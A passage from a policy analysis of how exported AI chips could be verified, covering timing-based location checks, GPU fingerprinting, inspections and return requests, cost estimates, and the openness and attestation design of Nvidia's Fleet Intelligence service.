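A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips showed that the basic exchange works. According to Transformer, it used rented Google Cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that a checking network would not need its own buildings. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calls this kind of prototype rudimentary. Neither source gives error figures, so the demonstration shows that an existing chip can take part but gives little evidence of how precisely a network of servers can locate it.

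Academic tests have measured precision, mostly for ordinary computers on the internet. The design note cites a 2022 study by Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz that located machines in Europe to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 computers. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), by Peiyao Sheng and three co-authors, reached similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. IAPS cites algorithms with a median error below 10 km where landmark coverage is excellent, though half the results were worse than the median. The studies in the design note took place in regions with dense, fast networks, and the note acknowledges that accuracy in the countries where chips are sold still needs testing.

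*BFT-PoLoc* is closer to the chip problem than most of this work because Sheng and colleagues designed it for participants who lie. It adds signatures to ordinary internet timing tools and combines the results so that a minority of dishonest participants cannot change the answer. Much of the earlier research assumed a milder opponent, such as a cloud company that saves money by quietly storing customers' data abroad.

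Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested timing on rented AI hardware to see whether a customer without special access can confirm that a chip is the promised model in the promised place. In one run, they timed signals from the rented machine to 48 public landmarks, of which 30 replied. The tightest limit from these timings placed the machine within 3,168 km of a landmark. This ruled out nine distant cities, including Tokyo and New York, but the test accepted Reykjavik as well as the real location, Sofia.

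They got much better results by measuring in the other direction. They had probes from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide public measurement network, time connections to a machine with an Nvidia B200. Of the 169 probes that replied, they discarded one because its delay was physically impossible for its registered position. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre that the provider had named, and their timings ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest probe had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which meant the machine was within 79 km of it. With an older Nvidia V100, 167 probes placed the machine only within 270 km, because the nearest reliable probe could only show that it was within 298 km.

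The two results show how much depends on having a landmark nearby. A reply as fast as the B200's would show that a chip in Hanoi was outside China, even if the signal is assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, while one like the V100's would not rule out much of Guangxi. But the trial was easier than real enforcement. Nobody was trying to defeat the check, and in the run for which Alpay and Alpay list the false locations, those locations were spread across the globe, so rejecting them does not show that the method can tell which side of a border a chip is on. The probes also timed the host machine's network connection, not a signed reply from the chip. The trial is therefore good evidence about the timing half of a check and weaker evidence about the whole.

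The other half, knowing which chip replied, normally depends on the secret key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tested a way to identify a chip without the key. Every chip has small manufacturing differences that affect how quickly its parts work. Tee and Happel's program makes many parts of a chip race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they finish is the chip's fingerprint. The manufacturer would record fingerprints before sale, and a server could later ask the chip to run the race again. The server chooses a number that changes the race each time, so an old answer is useless.

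They rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two such numbers, for 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run and every time from the better of two runs, although with a sample this small the true rate for two runs could be as low as 98.5%.

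Two other experiments support the idea that chips of one model can be told apart. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compared two L40 chips. Their average memory delays were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern of delays across each chip differed enough for a simple classifier to separate them every time. Alpay and Alpay ran an RTX 5090, a gaming chip, at full load for six hours, and its pattern barely changed. But fingerprints are only useful if they last for years, and Tee and Happel say researchers still need to test them after transport, after power cuts and over a range of temperatures. Researchers also need to test many more than 24 chips.

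The fingerprint's running time is a harder problem for location checks. Each run lasted about 2.9 seconds, and a check allows 100 km for each millisecond of delay, so a 1% variation in running time, or 29 milliseconds, would make the distance uncertain by 2,900 km. Tee and Happel list a consistent running time as a requirement, but their experiment tested identification, not distance. For now, fingerprints could serve as an occasional second test of a chip's identity, while the signed reply remains the practical basis for timing.

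### What a reply leaves open

A chip can reply only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the check therefore reveals nothing while a chip is being shipped or stored. This gap is serious because shell companies usually move chips on soon after they arrive. A check would reveal such a diversion later, when the chip failed to appear in the data centre named on the export papers.

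Silence is ambiguous too, since honest owners' chips are sometimes switched off or offline. As a hypothetical example, suppose a country has 100,000 covered chips, of which 3,000 have been diverted and are all silent. If 5% of the honestly held chips are also silent in a given month, that adds 4,850 silent chips, and only 38% of the silent chips are diverted. If investigators wait until a chip has been silent for three months, and only 1% of honestly held chips stay silent that long, the share rises to 76%. Waiting reduces pointless inquiries into honest owners, but it also gives smugglers three months before an investigation starts.

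When a chip doesn't respond, an investigator can use a register of chips to find out which company to ask and where the chip should be. The design note also proposes that owners report when they resell or retire a chip. These duties are simple for a large cloud provider but harder for a small neocloud that buys second-hand servers.

The result also depends on the security of the chip's key and of the landmark servers, which could report false times if compromised. If current chips don't protect their keys well enough, new chips with better security would probably take at least two years, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A separate secure processor mounted beside the chip might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing machines, if their owners could be found.

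IAPS expected even an imperfect check to deter companies that fear discovery. Against a government-backed opponent that does not mind being caught, it expected the check only to raise costs and occasionally expose something. It still considered the check worth having, just as a spam filter is useful even though some spam gets through.

### Documents, inspections, video and returned chips

The alternatives also have gaps. Avellar and Grunewald compared ten methods that the United States could introduce within about a year, six of which concern chip location. The table shows their ratings, which they describe as their own judgement rather than the result of tests.

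| Method | What happens | Effectiveness | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Auditors trace a random sample of chips from manufacturer to data centre | Low | None |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors visit, count chips and compare serial numbers | High | High |
| Fixed cameras | Inspectors watch the data centre through installed cameras | Medium | Some, mainly for setup |
| Video walkthrough | Staff carry a camera and follow an auditor's instructions | Medium | Some |
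| Return request | The owner must send back a randomly chosen chip within a day or two | High | Some |
| Timing check | Landmark servers time signed replies | High | None |

Avellar and Grunewald's "high" rating for timing checks looks generous. They define "high" as difficult to evade even for well-resourced companies with links to a state, yet they also say that the check can be evaded. IAPS, which first proposed the method for chips and where Grunewald works, had made weaker claims for it in 2024. The rating seems fair for a check on ordinary companies with a reputation to protect.

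Their rating for on-site inspections should be discounted too, because of the dummy servers in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald note that, according to the indictment, a defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. They recommend that inspectors get the names and credentials of company representatives beforehand, look for tampered labels and confirm that the machines work. Requiring a running chip to prove its identity would be an even stronger check.

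A timing check would have made the dummy servers much less useful. A dummy has no working chip and therefore no key, so it can't sign a reply, and the exporter would have received no replies from machines that were supposedly running in Thailand. The smugglers could have claimed that the servers were not yet installed. That would have worked for a while, but inspectors could then have asked to see a server switched on during their visit.

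Inspectors also need to know which chips they should find. Avellar and Grunewald note that US record-keeping rules do not generally require buyers to keep an inventory of their chips, and that export filings show what a buyer received over time, not what is in the building now. Auditors could check more sites than BIS can, but the US has no accreditation system for them yet.

Return requests avoid the problem of staged visits. BIS would choose serial numbers at random, and the owner would send those chips to an American embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. The deadline makes it hard to retrieve a chip from another country. If a company has diverted a tenth of its chips, just 20 random requests have an 88% chance of including at least one that it cannot produce. Avellar and Grunewald expect the burden to be small, because data centres already replace broken chips. A study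 of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year. BIS could also lend the owner a spare chip.

They rate return requests as only "relatively invasive", but some foreign buyers will find them more invasive than that. The owner has to hand hardware to American officials in a building that its own government cannot enter, and trust that the hardware comes back unchanged. A bank or a ministry might well refuse. A timing check reaches every connected chip without removing any from the rack, so it probably gives buyers less reason to switch suppliers for the same amount of verification.

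Video raises fewer of these worries, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI can now generate a convincing live feed of a compliant data centre. Auditors can respond by giving staff unpredictable instructions, such as to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Documents are the least intrusive option but are easy to forge. Avellar and Grunewald think tracing them works only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication, and mainly for direct sales by American companies, because following chips through hundreds of foreign resellers would need other governments' cooperation.

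They recommend combining the methods, with continuous timing checks, video to follow up anomalies, and inspector visits when the risk is high. A company whose chips reply promptly would rarely be inspected in person, an advantage for buyers that the ratings don't include. If BIS put that arrangement in writing, timing checks would give buyers a reason to accept American chips in countries where the alternative is a visit.

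The warning against relying on any single method comes from nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency once concentrated on facilities that countries declared, and it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. Timing checks have the same weakness because they only cover registered chips.

### Why the cost estimates differ

In 2024, IAPS estimated that setting up the whole system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald, like CSIS, estimate that the firmware alone would cost under $1 million and that landmark servers would cost up to another $12.5 million a year.

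The estimates differ in the number of servers and the price of each. IAPS assumed at most several dozen landmark servers and roughly estimated that each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Forty of them would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years, which fits the estimate of less than $1 million. According to Transformer, the higher estimate assumes up to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each.

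Neither server count is obviously wrong. A few dozen landmarks might be enough to show that chips in Western Europe or Brazil are not in China, but Hanoi and Taipei need more because they are much closer to it. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites research that fewer than 500 landmarks can give good accuracy worldwide, and suggests that a network concentrated around the countries where smuggling is likeliest could be smaller and cheaper. The price of $25,000 a server also looks high beside the 2024 estimate, although it may include better security and staff. Planners should probably budget for the larger network and expect to spend less.

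The difference between the estimates hardly matters to the buyer's decision, because even $12.5 million a year comes to about $2 for each of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Labour costs more. Somebody has to investigate chips that do not respond, and every data centre has to adjust its firewall to let the checks through. Buyers bear part of these labour costs, which the published estimates for servers and firmware do not include.

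The time it would take is less certain than the price. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer now at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told AI Frontiers that he did not think the firmware would be much work. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months. Both estimates assume that the chip's existing key is good enough.

### What the check reveals about the buyer

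Defenders of timing checks usually argue that the checks reveal little about a chip's location. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the check would not even reveal exactly where a chip is. That is true of a single check with distant servers, which may place the chip only within a circle with a radius of 1,000 km.

A complete system can reveal more. Closer landmark servers give a more precise location, and the B200 trial reached 44 km with public probes. If every chip identifies itself, the server operator can also count the chips running at a site and see when the number changes. IAPS listed this as a possible benefit, suggesting that regulators could detect large groups of chips in one region, which might be training an AI model, and roughly estimate the model's size. A cloud company willing to reveal its country might object strongly to revealing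 the size of its newest cluster. The design note's extra checks, such as tracing network routes and asking internet providers about them, would also reveal information about the buyer's network.

Designers can limit what the operator learns, at some cost in verification.

The simplest way to limit what a location check reveals is to report only the country, or only whether the chip is in a permitted area. An enforcement agency looking for diverted chips needs little else. The server's operator could keep the raw timing data and delete it after a set period unless the chip failed the check. The checks would be almost as useful for verification, because an investigator could still ask for the details of failures. But the operator would still see all the data, so the buyer would have to trust the operator.

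Buyers have more control if the chip starts the check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for AI chips with stronger built-in security, describes a version in which the chip contacts a landmark server, perhaps without identifying itself, and times the reply. The chip then signs a statement such as "this device is in an allowable area", and nobody else learns the measurement. However, an outsider has to rely on the chip's clock and calculation as well as its key, and the proposal assumes stronger protection against tampering than current chips have. Owners could have some of this control now. Under Avellar and Grunewald's plan, BIS would ask the exporter or the owner to start the check, so the owner would at least know when each one takes place.

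O'Gara and colleagues similarly treat a location check as something owners could use to show, at low cost, that they still have their chips. Some customers already want that kind of proof for their own reasons. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026), submitted in March 2026, is a draft technical standard for proving where cloud software runs without giving up privacy. Its five authors work for JPMorgan Chase, Intel, Telefonica, Oracle and Aryaka. A bank that must keep its data in one country can use such a proof to check its cloud provider, as Alpay and Alpay's tenant could. If the same feature serves both the regulator and the customer, buyers have less reason to see it as foreign surveillance.

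Who runs the landmark servers matters most to buyers who distrust the US government. Avellar and Grunewald would have the chip manufacturers run the servers, which for a Malaysian or Brazilian buyer means an American company that must obey American courts. A neutral operator, such as an internet exchange or a body set up by several governments, would remove much of this objection, and the timing works the same whoever owns the server. But the US government would then have to trust servers it doesn't control. The approach in *BFT-PoLoc* could help, because its result stays reliable as long as only a minority of the landmarks are dishonest. If Nvidia, the buyer's government and a neutral body each ran a minority of the servers, none of them could falsify a location alone, though each would still see the times its own servers recorded.

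Using public probes requires the least trust in any operator. Alpay and Alpay included the reference number of their RIPE Atlas measurement in their certificate, so anyone can look up the same data and repeat the calculation. The data also shows everyone where the machine is, which may be acceptable for a commercial cloud but not for a defence ministry.

A location check can collect only location data. The protocol needs a random number, a signature and a clock, not temperature, power draw or a list of running jobs. But a manufacturer may combine the check with other monitoring. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, Nvidia presents its delay-based location feature as part of a service for monitoring a data centre's health and inventory. A buyer who accepts the timing check but doesn't want to share the other data needs a way to see exactly what the software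 sends.

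## What a buyer can check in open code

A buyer can find out what monitoring software sends if the manufacturer publishes its source code. For Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia has published the source code of the program that runs on the buyer's servers, but not of the chip's firmware or the service that receives the data. A buyer can therefore check most of the data that leaves its servers, but has to trust Nvidia about what the chip does and what happens to the data afterwards.

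### From optional service to requirement

In December 2025 Nvidia announced an "opt-in, customer-installed service" to help data centres keep their chips running efficiently. It promised to publish the source code of the part that customers install and said that the software could not change a chip's settings. It also denied that its GPUs contained tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The announcement covered power, heat and faulty parts and did not mention smuggling. But Reuters reported that the software could also estimate a chip's location from the time messages took to travel between the customer's systems and Nvidia's servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, Nvidia had demonstrated this feature only in confidence and had not denied or formally confirmed that it existed.

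Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service became generally available on 11 May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It was still optional, and free for owners, operators and tenants of Nvidia's data centre chips. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region now had to register with the service to become official Nvidia partners. Companies could apparently still refuse and go without partner status.

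On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States. It said the software lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia did not specify the penalties or, at first, which generations of chips the requirement covered. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) noted that there was no start date either. It was also unclear how many companies were affected, because CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reported that the rule applied to "some" overseas providers, while Nvidia's own wording had no exceptions.

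Nvidia said that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. That is under 2% of the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026, and fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. So the tool has been tried on working machines, but almost entirely by customers who chose to install it, and hardly at all at companies that would rather not have it.

By December the stated purpose had changed as well. On 3 December Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that the company had introduced Fleet Intelligence to detect and prevent chip smuggling, and that no company could stop smuggling alone (TRT Haber, *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*). A buyer who had relied on the word "opt-in" a year earlier could not have predicted this from the source code, because Nvidia changed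 its terms of business, and only a contract can protect a buyer against such a change.

### The agent, the attestation service and the cloud service

Fleet Intelligence has three main parts, and Nvidia has opened them to very different degrees.

The host agent is a small program that the customer installs on each server. Nvidia (2026) published it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read, copy, change and redistribute the code. The agent collects readings on the GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory and errors, along with details of the server's processor, disk, network and drivers. It does not alter the machine.

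Buyers can check the agent's output without being programmers. Nvidia's *Usage*, the agent's manual, describes an offline mode that writes the data to files on the customer's disk, in a format that a spreadsheet can open. A company could run the agent in this mode for five minutes on one server before connecting anything to Nvidia. Its engineers would still need to read the code that sends data over the internet, to check that the connected agent does not transmit more than the offline one records.

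The customer also controls whether the agent reports at all. An administrator can stop it, or unenrol it, which deletes its credentials and ends reporting until someone enrols it again. That suited a voluntary service, but under a compulsory one, a missing report is as ambiguous as a missing response in a timing check, because an owner who still has the chips may have switched the agent off.

The location shown on the dashboard is weaker evidence than it looks because the customer chooses it. Customers sort their machines into "compute zones", which Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes as machines in similar places, such as a data centre, a state or a country. In newer versions, the customer's own agent supplies the label, according to Nvidia's later *Inventory* documentation. A smuggler in Shenzhen could therefore label machines "Johor". Independent evidence would have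 to come from the delay in the replies. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that the system uses such delays, but TecnoAndroid noted that Nvidia had not explained how it would check locations during audits.

Reading the agent's code would not settle this either. Any server can time how long a remote computer takes to acknowledge a message, so Nvidia could estimate the distance to every enrolled machine from ordinary connections, even if the agent had no location code. To find out whether it does, buyers need a statement from Nvidia about its servers.

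The attestation service checks that a GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. In the process Nvidia described when it released the tool, the agent collects digital fingerprints of the GPU's firmware and settings, called measurements. The GPU signs them with a key whose certificate leads back to Nvidia. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware. Fleet Intelligence receives a pass or fail result once a day or whenever the customer requests one.

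At release, attestation worked only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The agent can monitor the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, but Nvidia's installation notes say those chips are supported "without attestation". An H200's identity is therefore only what the software on the owner's server reports, and an owner who edits the open code could report any serial number. The owner of a Blackwell chip can withhold the signed answer but cannot forge it unless the signing key has leaked. The same requirement applied to both generations would therefore verify much less for Hopper chips, including the H200, which the United States has licensed for sale to China.

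The cloud service that stores the data and draws the dashboards is closed-source. Nvidia has published the source of a command-line program for querying the service and a formal description of the requests the service accepts, according to the program's documentation. The service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer changes the period. Nvidia also says it will continuously gather anonymous signals about faults across all installations to help it predict failures. That may well be useful to customers, but a buyer cannot see how Nvidia makes the data anonymous.

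| Part | Where it runs | What the buyer can read | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host agent | Buyer's server | All its source code and its output | Nothing in the agent itself |
| Driver and management libraries | Buyer's server | Some of the source code | The rest, including code that fetches GPU data |
| GPU firmware | The chip | Its measurements, to compare with Nvidia's values | The source code |
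| Attestation | Buyer's server and Nvidia's | The checking tools and the result | How Nvidia produces the reference values |
| Cloud service | Nvidia's servers | Its interface and the buyer's own records | The code, and Nvidia's internal use of the data |

A buyer who reads the agent's source code can see what the agent does with a temperature reading, but can see only some of the code that produced the reading. According to Nvidia's *Architecture*, GPU data passes through Nvidia's driver, then a management library called NVML, and then a program called DCGM before it reaches the agent. Nvidia opened part of its Linux driver in 2022 but supplies NVML only as a compiled file. Nvidia calls DCGM open source, but the version that the agent's installation notes require has "proprietary" in its name.

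It is also unclear how a customer's verification results would reach the US government. In Nvidia's announcement, customers use the tool to verify their products for BIS audits, which suggests that they hand over their own reports. TechRadar described the requirement as letting Nvidia verify products during BIS inspections. Buyers would care a great deal about the difference, because they may not see what the government receives if Nvidia does the verification. Nvidia could clarify this with one sentence in its contracts.

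### What source code, builds and attestation each prove

Published source code shows what the programmers intended the software to do. A reader can see what data the agent collects and which address it sends them to, and can look for commands that would change the chip. If Nvidia added a command to slow down a GPU, anyone comparing the new code with the old could notice it.

Open code protects buyers only if somebody keeps checking it. In April 2026 the agent supported three generations of GPU, and by August its pre-installation check accepted five. That change was harmless, and it was visible because the project is public, but a bank that had examined the April version would need to review what changed before installing each update. Security staff at a large cloud company can do this, but a neocloud with thirty employees probably relies on others.

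Buyers also can't be certain from source code what is in the file they install. Intruders whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence got into the build system of SolarWinds, an American maker of network software, and swapped in their own code while the compiler was running. Anyone reading the company's stored source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the result as a genuine update, and up to 18,000 customers installed it before the attack was discovered in December 2020.

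Nvidia supplies checksums with each release of the agent and, in *Releases*, tells users to verify their downloads with them. A checksum is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes. It catches a damaged download, but an intruder who can replace the file on the download page can usually replace its checksum too. A digital signature is better because the intruder would also need the signing key. However, a signature shows only who released a file, and SolarWinds' customers received compromised updates with valid signatures.

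A reproducible build closes most of this gap by ensuring that the same source code and tools always produce exactly the same file. Anyone can then compile the published code and compare the result's fingerprint with that of the official download. This takes some work, because compilers tend to add the build time or a folder name to the file, and two versions of a compiler may translate the same line differently, but the practice is established. Volunteers who maintain Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, each compile a new release on their own machines and publish signed fingerprints, so an attacker would have to compromise many of them at once.

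Volunteers who compile the same source code and get matching results can still all miss a backdoor if they use the same compromised compiler. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler could insert a backdoor into the programs it translated, and into new copies of itself, without leaving any trace in the source code. Using different compilers to check one another makes this attack much harder.

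A buyer who doubts Nvidia's packages can compile its own copy of the host agent and run that instead, because the project includes instructions for building it from source. The buyer cannot do the same for the GPU's firmware, because it doesn't have the source code.

Attestation connects a file to a running chip. Write *m* for the measurement that the chip signs and *r* for the reference value that the manufacturer publishes. If

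*m* = *r*

then the chip started with the firmware that the manufacturer approved, provided that the key is safe and the part of the chip that took the measurement is honest. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* calls the reference values "golden" measurements, and Nvidia signs them. But a buyer learns only that the firmware is the one Nvidia intended, and if Nvidia itself had put a hidden function in the firmware, the chip would pass.

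The buyer could learn much more if the firmware were open and its build reproducible. It could then compile the source code *s* and calculate the fingerprint itself, and it would want to see

*m* = *H*(*B*(*s*))

where *B* is the build and *H* the function that produces the fingerprint. Now the reference value no longer depends on the manufacturer's word. The buyer, the US government and a third country could each calculate it, and all would know that the chip had started with the code they had read.

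Fleet Intelligence has parts of this chain, but neither its agent nor the GPU's firmware has all of them. Nvidia has published the agent's source, so the customer can see what the agent is meant to do. But attestation does not measure the agent, so the customer cannot prove to Nvidia that it is running an unaltered copy. Attestation does measure the firmware, so Nvidia can prove which firmware the GPU runs, but Nvidia has not published the source that would show the customer what the firmware does.

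Nvidia's *Command Reference* for the attestation tools shows that an owner can run the comparison on its own machine without sending the measurements to Nvidia. But the tool's options still point to Nvidia for the reference values and for confirmation that a certificate is valid. Using another company's checker doesn't solve the problem either. Intel has a separate attestation service for its own processors, but in a system that combines an Intel processor with an Nvidia GPU, Nvidia's service still checks the GPU.

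Attestation also doesn't prove where a GPU is. If an owner claims that a GPU in Shenzhen is in Bangkok, a computer in Bangkok could receive a random number from the checking server, forward it to the GPU and return the GPU's genuine signature. The round trip between the cities is about 3,500 km, which adds at least 17 milliseconds over optical fibre. A landmark server near Bangkok could detect this delay by timing the signed reply, but not by timing only the connection to the Bangkok computer. Published accounts of Fleet Intelligence describe timing between customers' systems and Nvidia's servers, but they don't make clear whether Nvidia times the GPU's signed reply. For verification, this matters more than the accuracy of the location estimate, which Voltgrid News, citing the research centre CSET, puts at about 20 miles at best.

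None of these methods can show that the hardware has no hidden function. A measurement covers only firmware, so it would miss a secret circuit. The circuit that takes the measurement could also be designed to report the approved fingerprint while something else was running. Testing the chip from outside helps little, because testers would never accidentally trigger a circuit that responds only to one long secret number. Nvidia's statements that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors may well be true, but the open agent is not evidence for them.

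### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Some engineers have responded by publishing the hardware design as well. Two projects have done this for the root of trust, the small part of a computer that holds the secret key and takes the measurements that everything else depends on.

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra in 2022. It is a block of circuitry that companies can build into their data centre processors, including AI chips. The project publishes the detailed circuit description, the permanent start-up code and the firmware, so outsiders can examine every step from switching on the chip to signing a measurement. In a timing check, Caliptra could sign the landmark server's random number, and a buyer could check what the signing code can access.

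Google and lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England, introduced OpenTitan with several partners in 2019, before Caliptra. The Taiwanese chipmaker Nuvoton began producing it in 2025, which shows that an open security design can reach commercial production. In its main form, OpenTitan is a separate chip on a computer's circuit board that checks the computer's firmware before it starts. It can verify the server that holds a GPU, but not a GPU that has its own processor and closed firmware. Caliptra suits AI accelerators better because it goes inside the chip.

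Companies that helped design Caliptra don't have to put it in every product. Nvidia was a founder, but its description of Fleet Intelligence traces the GPU's signing certificates to "NVIDIA root of trust" and does not mention Caliptra. A buyer should therefore ask about each model rather than assume that a Blackwell chip has an open root of trust. A government could speed up adoption by treating attestations from open roots of trust as stronger evidence, without forbidding closed ones. This would not help chips already in use, because nobody can add circuitry to a finished processor.

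Even a chip that contains Caliptra is mostly closed. The root of trust is a tiny part of an AI accelerator, and the manufacturer keeps the calculating circuits, memory controllers and network links around it secret. A buyer also cannot easily confirm that the factory built the block as published. Laboratories can grind down a sample and photograph its layers, but this destroys the sample, is expensive on modern chips and does not directly show that other chips are the same. Open hardware reduces what a buyer must take on trust from the whole security system to the factory and the closed parts of the chip. That is a real gain for a company choosing between suppliers, but it will not satisfy a defence ministry that suspects the manufacturer.

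### Flaws and trade secrets

The most obvious drawback of openness for the manufacturer is that attackers can read the code too. The notes for version 1.3.0 of the host agent list a fix that prevents SQL injection, a common attack that hides database commands in an ordinary request. Anyone could see the fix, work out the flaw and look for servers that had not yet installed the update. Owners of closed software face the same risk, though, because attackers routinely compare the old and new versions of a compiled file to find out what changed.

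Secrecy does not always protect permanent code. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the closed start-up code of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch games console. Because the code was permanently fixed in the chip, no update could repair the consoles already sold. Public review before production might have found the mistake, which is the best argument for opening start-up code while engineers can still change it.

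Opening old firmware all at once is riskier. Millions of chips already run it, and attackers might find flaws faster than Nvidia could fix them. Some of those attackers would be trying to extract a chip's key, which would defeat the location check. It would be sensible for Nvidia to open new code before it ships and let private reviewers examine the old code before the public can. Buyers would wait longer to see the old code, but this avoids making today's checks easier to cheat.

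Nvidia also has trade secrets to protect. Competitors, including Huawei, would learn something from reading its GPU firmware, which manages power, memory and the division of work. But a location check needs only the small part that signs the server's random number and protects the key, and Nvidia could publish that part alone. It would have to be separate enough from the closed firmware that the closed firmware could neither reach the key nor change the answer, or publishing it would prove little.

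The power readings that Fleet Intelligence collects could expose a buyer's training schedule, which the buyer may want to keep secret. The agent's manual describes a setting that turns individual components on or off, so a customer may be able to send less data. Nvidia has not said whether neoclouds under the new requirement may turn off everything except identity and location. Allowing this would barely weaken verification and would remove a reason to prefer another supplier.

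### Altered code and signed releases

The hardest conflict is over altered code, because the Apache licence lets an owner read the agent and change it to give false answers. Forbidding changes would make the answers more reliable but the software less open, because an owner could no longer remove a function it disliked or repair a flaw without waiting for Nvidia.

Programmers have argued since the 2000s about whether people should be able to run modified open code on devices they own. TiVo sold video recorders built on Linux, the open-source operating system, and published its changes to the code, as the licence required. But the recorders would run only versions that TiVo had signed, so owners could read and modify the software but couldn't use their modified version on the machine they had bought. The Free Software Foundation objected and added a rule against the practice to the next version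 of its licence. If a government required a chip check that worked this way, foreign buyers would make the same complaint.

The conflict is smaller if the chip records what it runs instead of refusing to run it. Engineers call this measured boot, in contrast to secure boot, which blocks unapproved code. Signed releases then tell an outsider which answers to believe:

1. The developers publish the source code, and several independent parties compile it and get the same file.
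2. The manufacturer signs the file and enters its fingerprint in a public log, which keeps every old entry so that nobody can quietly issue a special version to one customer.
3. The owner installs the release, or installs an altered version.
4. When the chip starts, its root of trust takes a fingerprint of whatever code the owner installed.
5. During a check, the chip signs the server's random number together with that fingerprint.
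6. The server accepts the answer only if the fingerprint is in the log.

An owner who changes the code keeps a working machine, but the machine can't pass the location check while running that code. The cause of the failure is clear because the server receives an unfamiliar fingerprint, and its operator can ask the owner about it. A failed check is better than a false location. The owner could submit its changes for approval or go back to the official release whenever it needs to prove where its chips are.

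This only works if altered code cannot borrow the identity of approved code. Caliptra uses a method called DICE, in which the chip calculates a new key from its built-in secret and the fingerprint of the code it is about to run. In simplified form,

*k* = *f*(*S*, *H*(*c*))

where *S* is the secret, *c* the code and *f* a one-way function. If anyone changes the code, the fingerprint changes and so does the key. The altered program never holds the key of the original, so it cannot sign in its name. The chip erases or locks away *S* before the program starts, so the program cannot calculate other keys either.

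Applying measured boot to all the firmware on a GPU is harder. Some firmware controls voltage and cooling, so a careless change could damage the chip, and the manufacturer has good reason to require its own signature on that firmware. The host agent and the small location program are better candidates for measured boot. A rule that is fair to buyers would let only the manufacturer approve the firmware that keeps the chip safe and let the owner change anything else, though the changed code would then fail the check.

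Buyers must still trust the manufacturer not to sign a harmful update later. The public log makes such a release visible, but only after it exists. Owners are safer if the chip also requires their signature, which Caliptra allows. An owner can then refuse a firmware update that its own staff have not examined. A buyer worried about a remote switch would value this, since Nvidia could not install one on a running chip without the buyer's consent. Owners could also put off security repairs, so a government would want a deadline after which an old release no longer passes the check.

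A failed check should have modest consequences for the same reason. If the chip keeps working, an honest owner running a release that is removed from the approved list has to explain the failed check and perhaps accept an inspection. But if a failed check stops the chip, whoever controls the list can shut down data centres by deleting an entry.

Nvidia could adopt much of this for Fleet Intelligence without new hardware. It could make the agent's builds reproducible, log each release publicly and state which data the requirement covers. Proving to Nvidia that a server runs an unaltered agent is harder, because both the server and the GPU would need a root of trust. Checking location doesn't require a trustworthy agent, though, if the GPU signs the timed reply. Only Nvidia can open the GPU's closed firmware. Until it does, buyers who want more than Nvidia's assurance have to rely on examiners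 whom Nvidia allows to see the code. Nvidia has accepted the principle of outside review. When it rejected kill switches in August 2025, it said that product security depends partly on "independent validation" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025).

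## What outside testing did for Clipper, Huawei and Kaspersky

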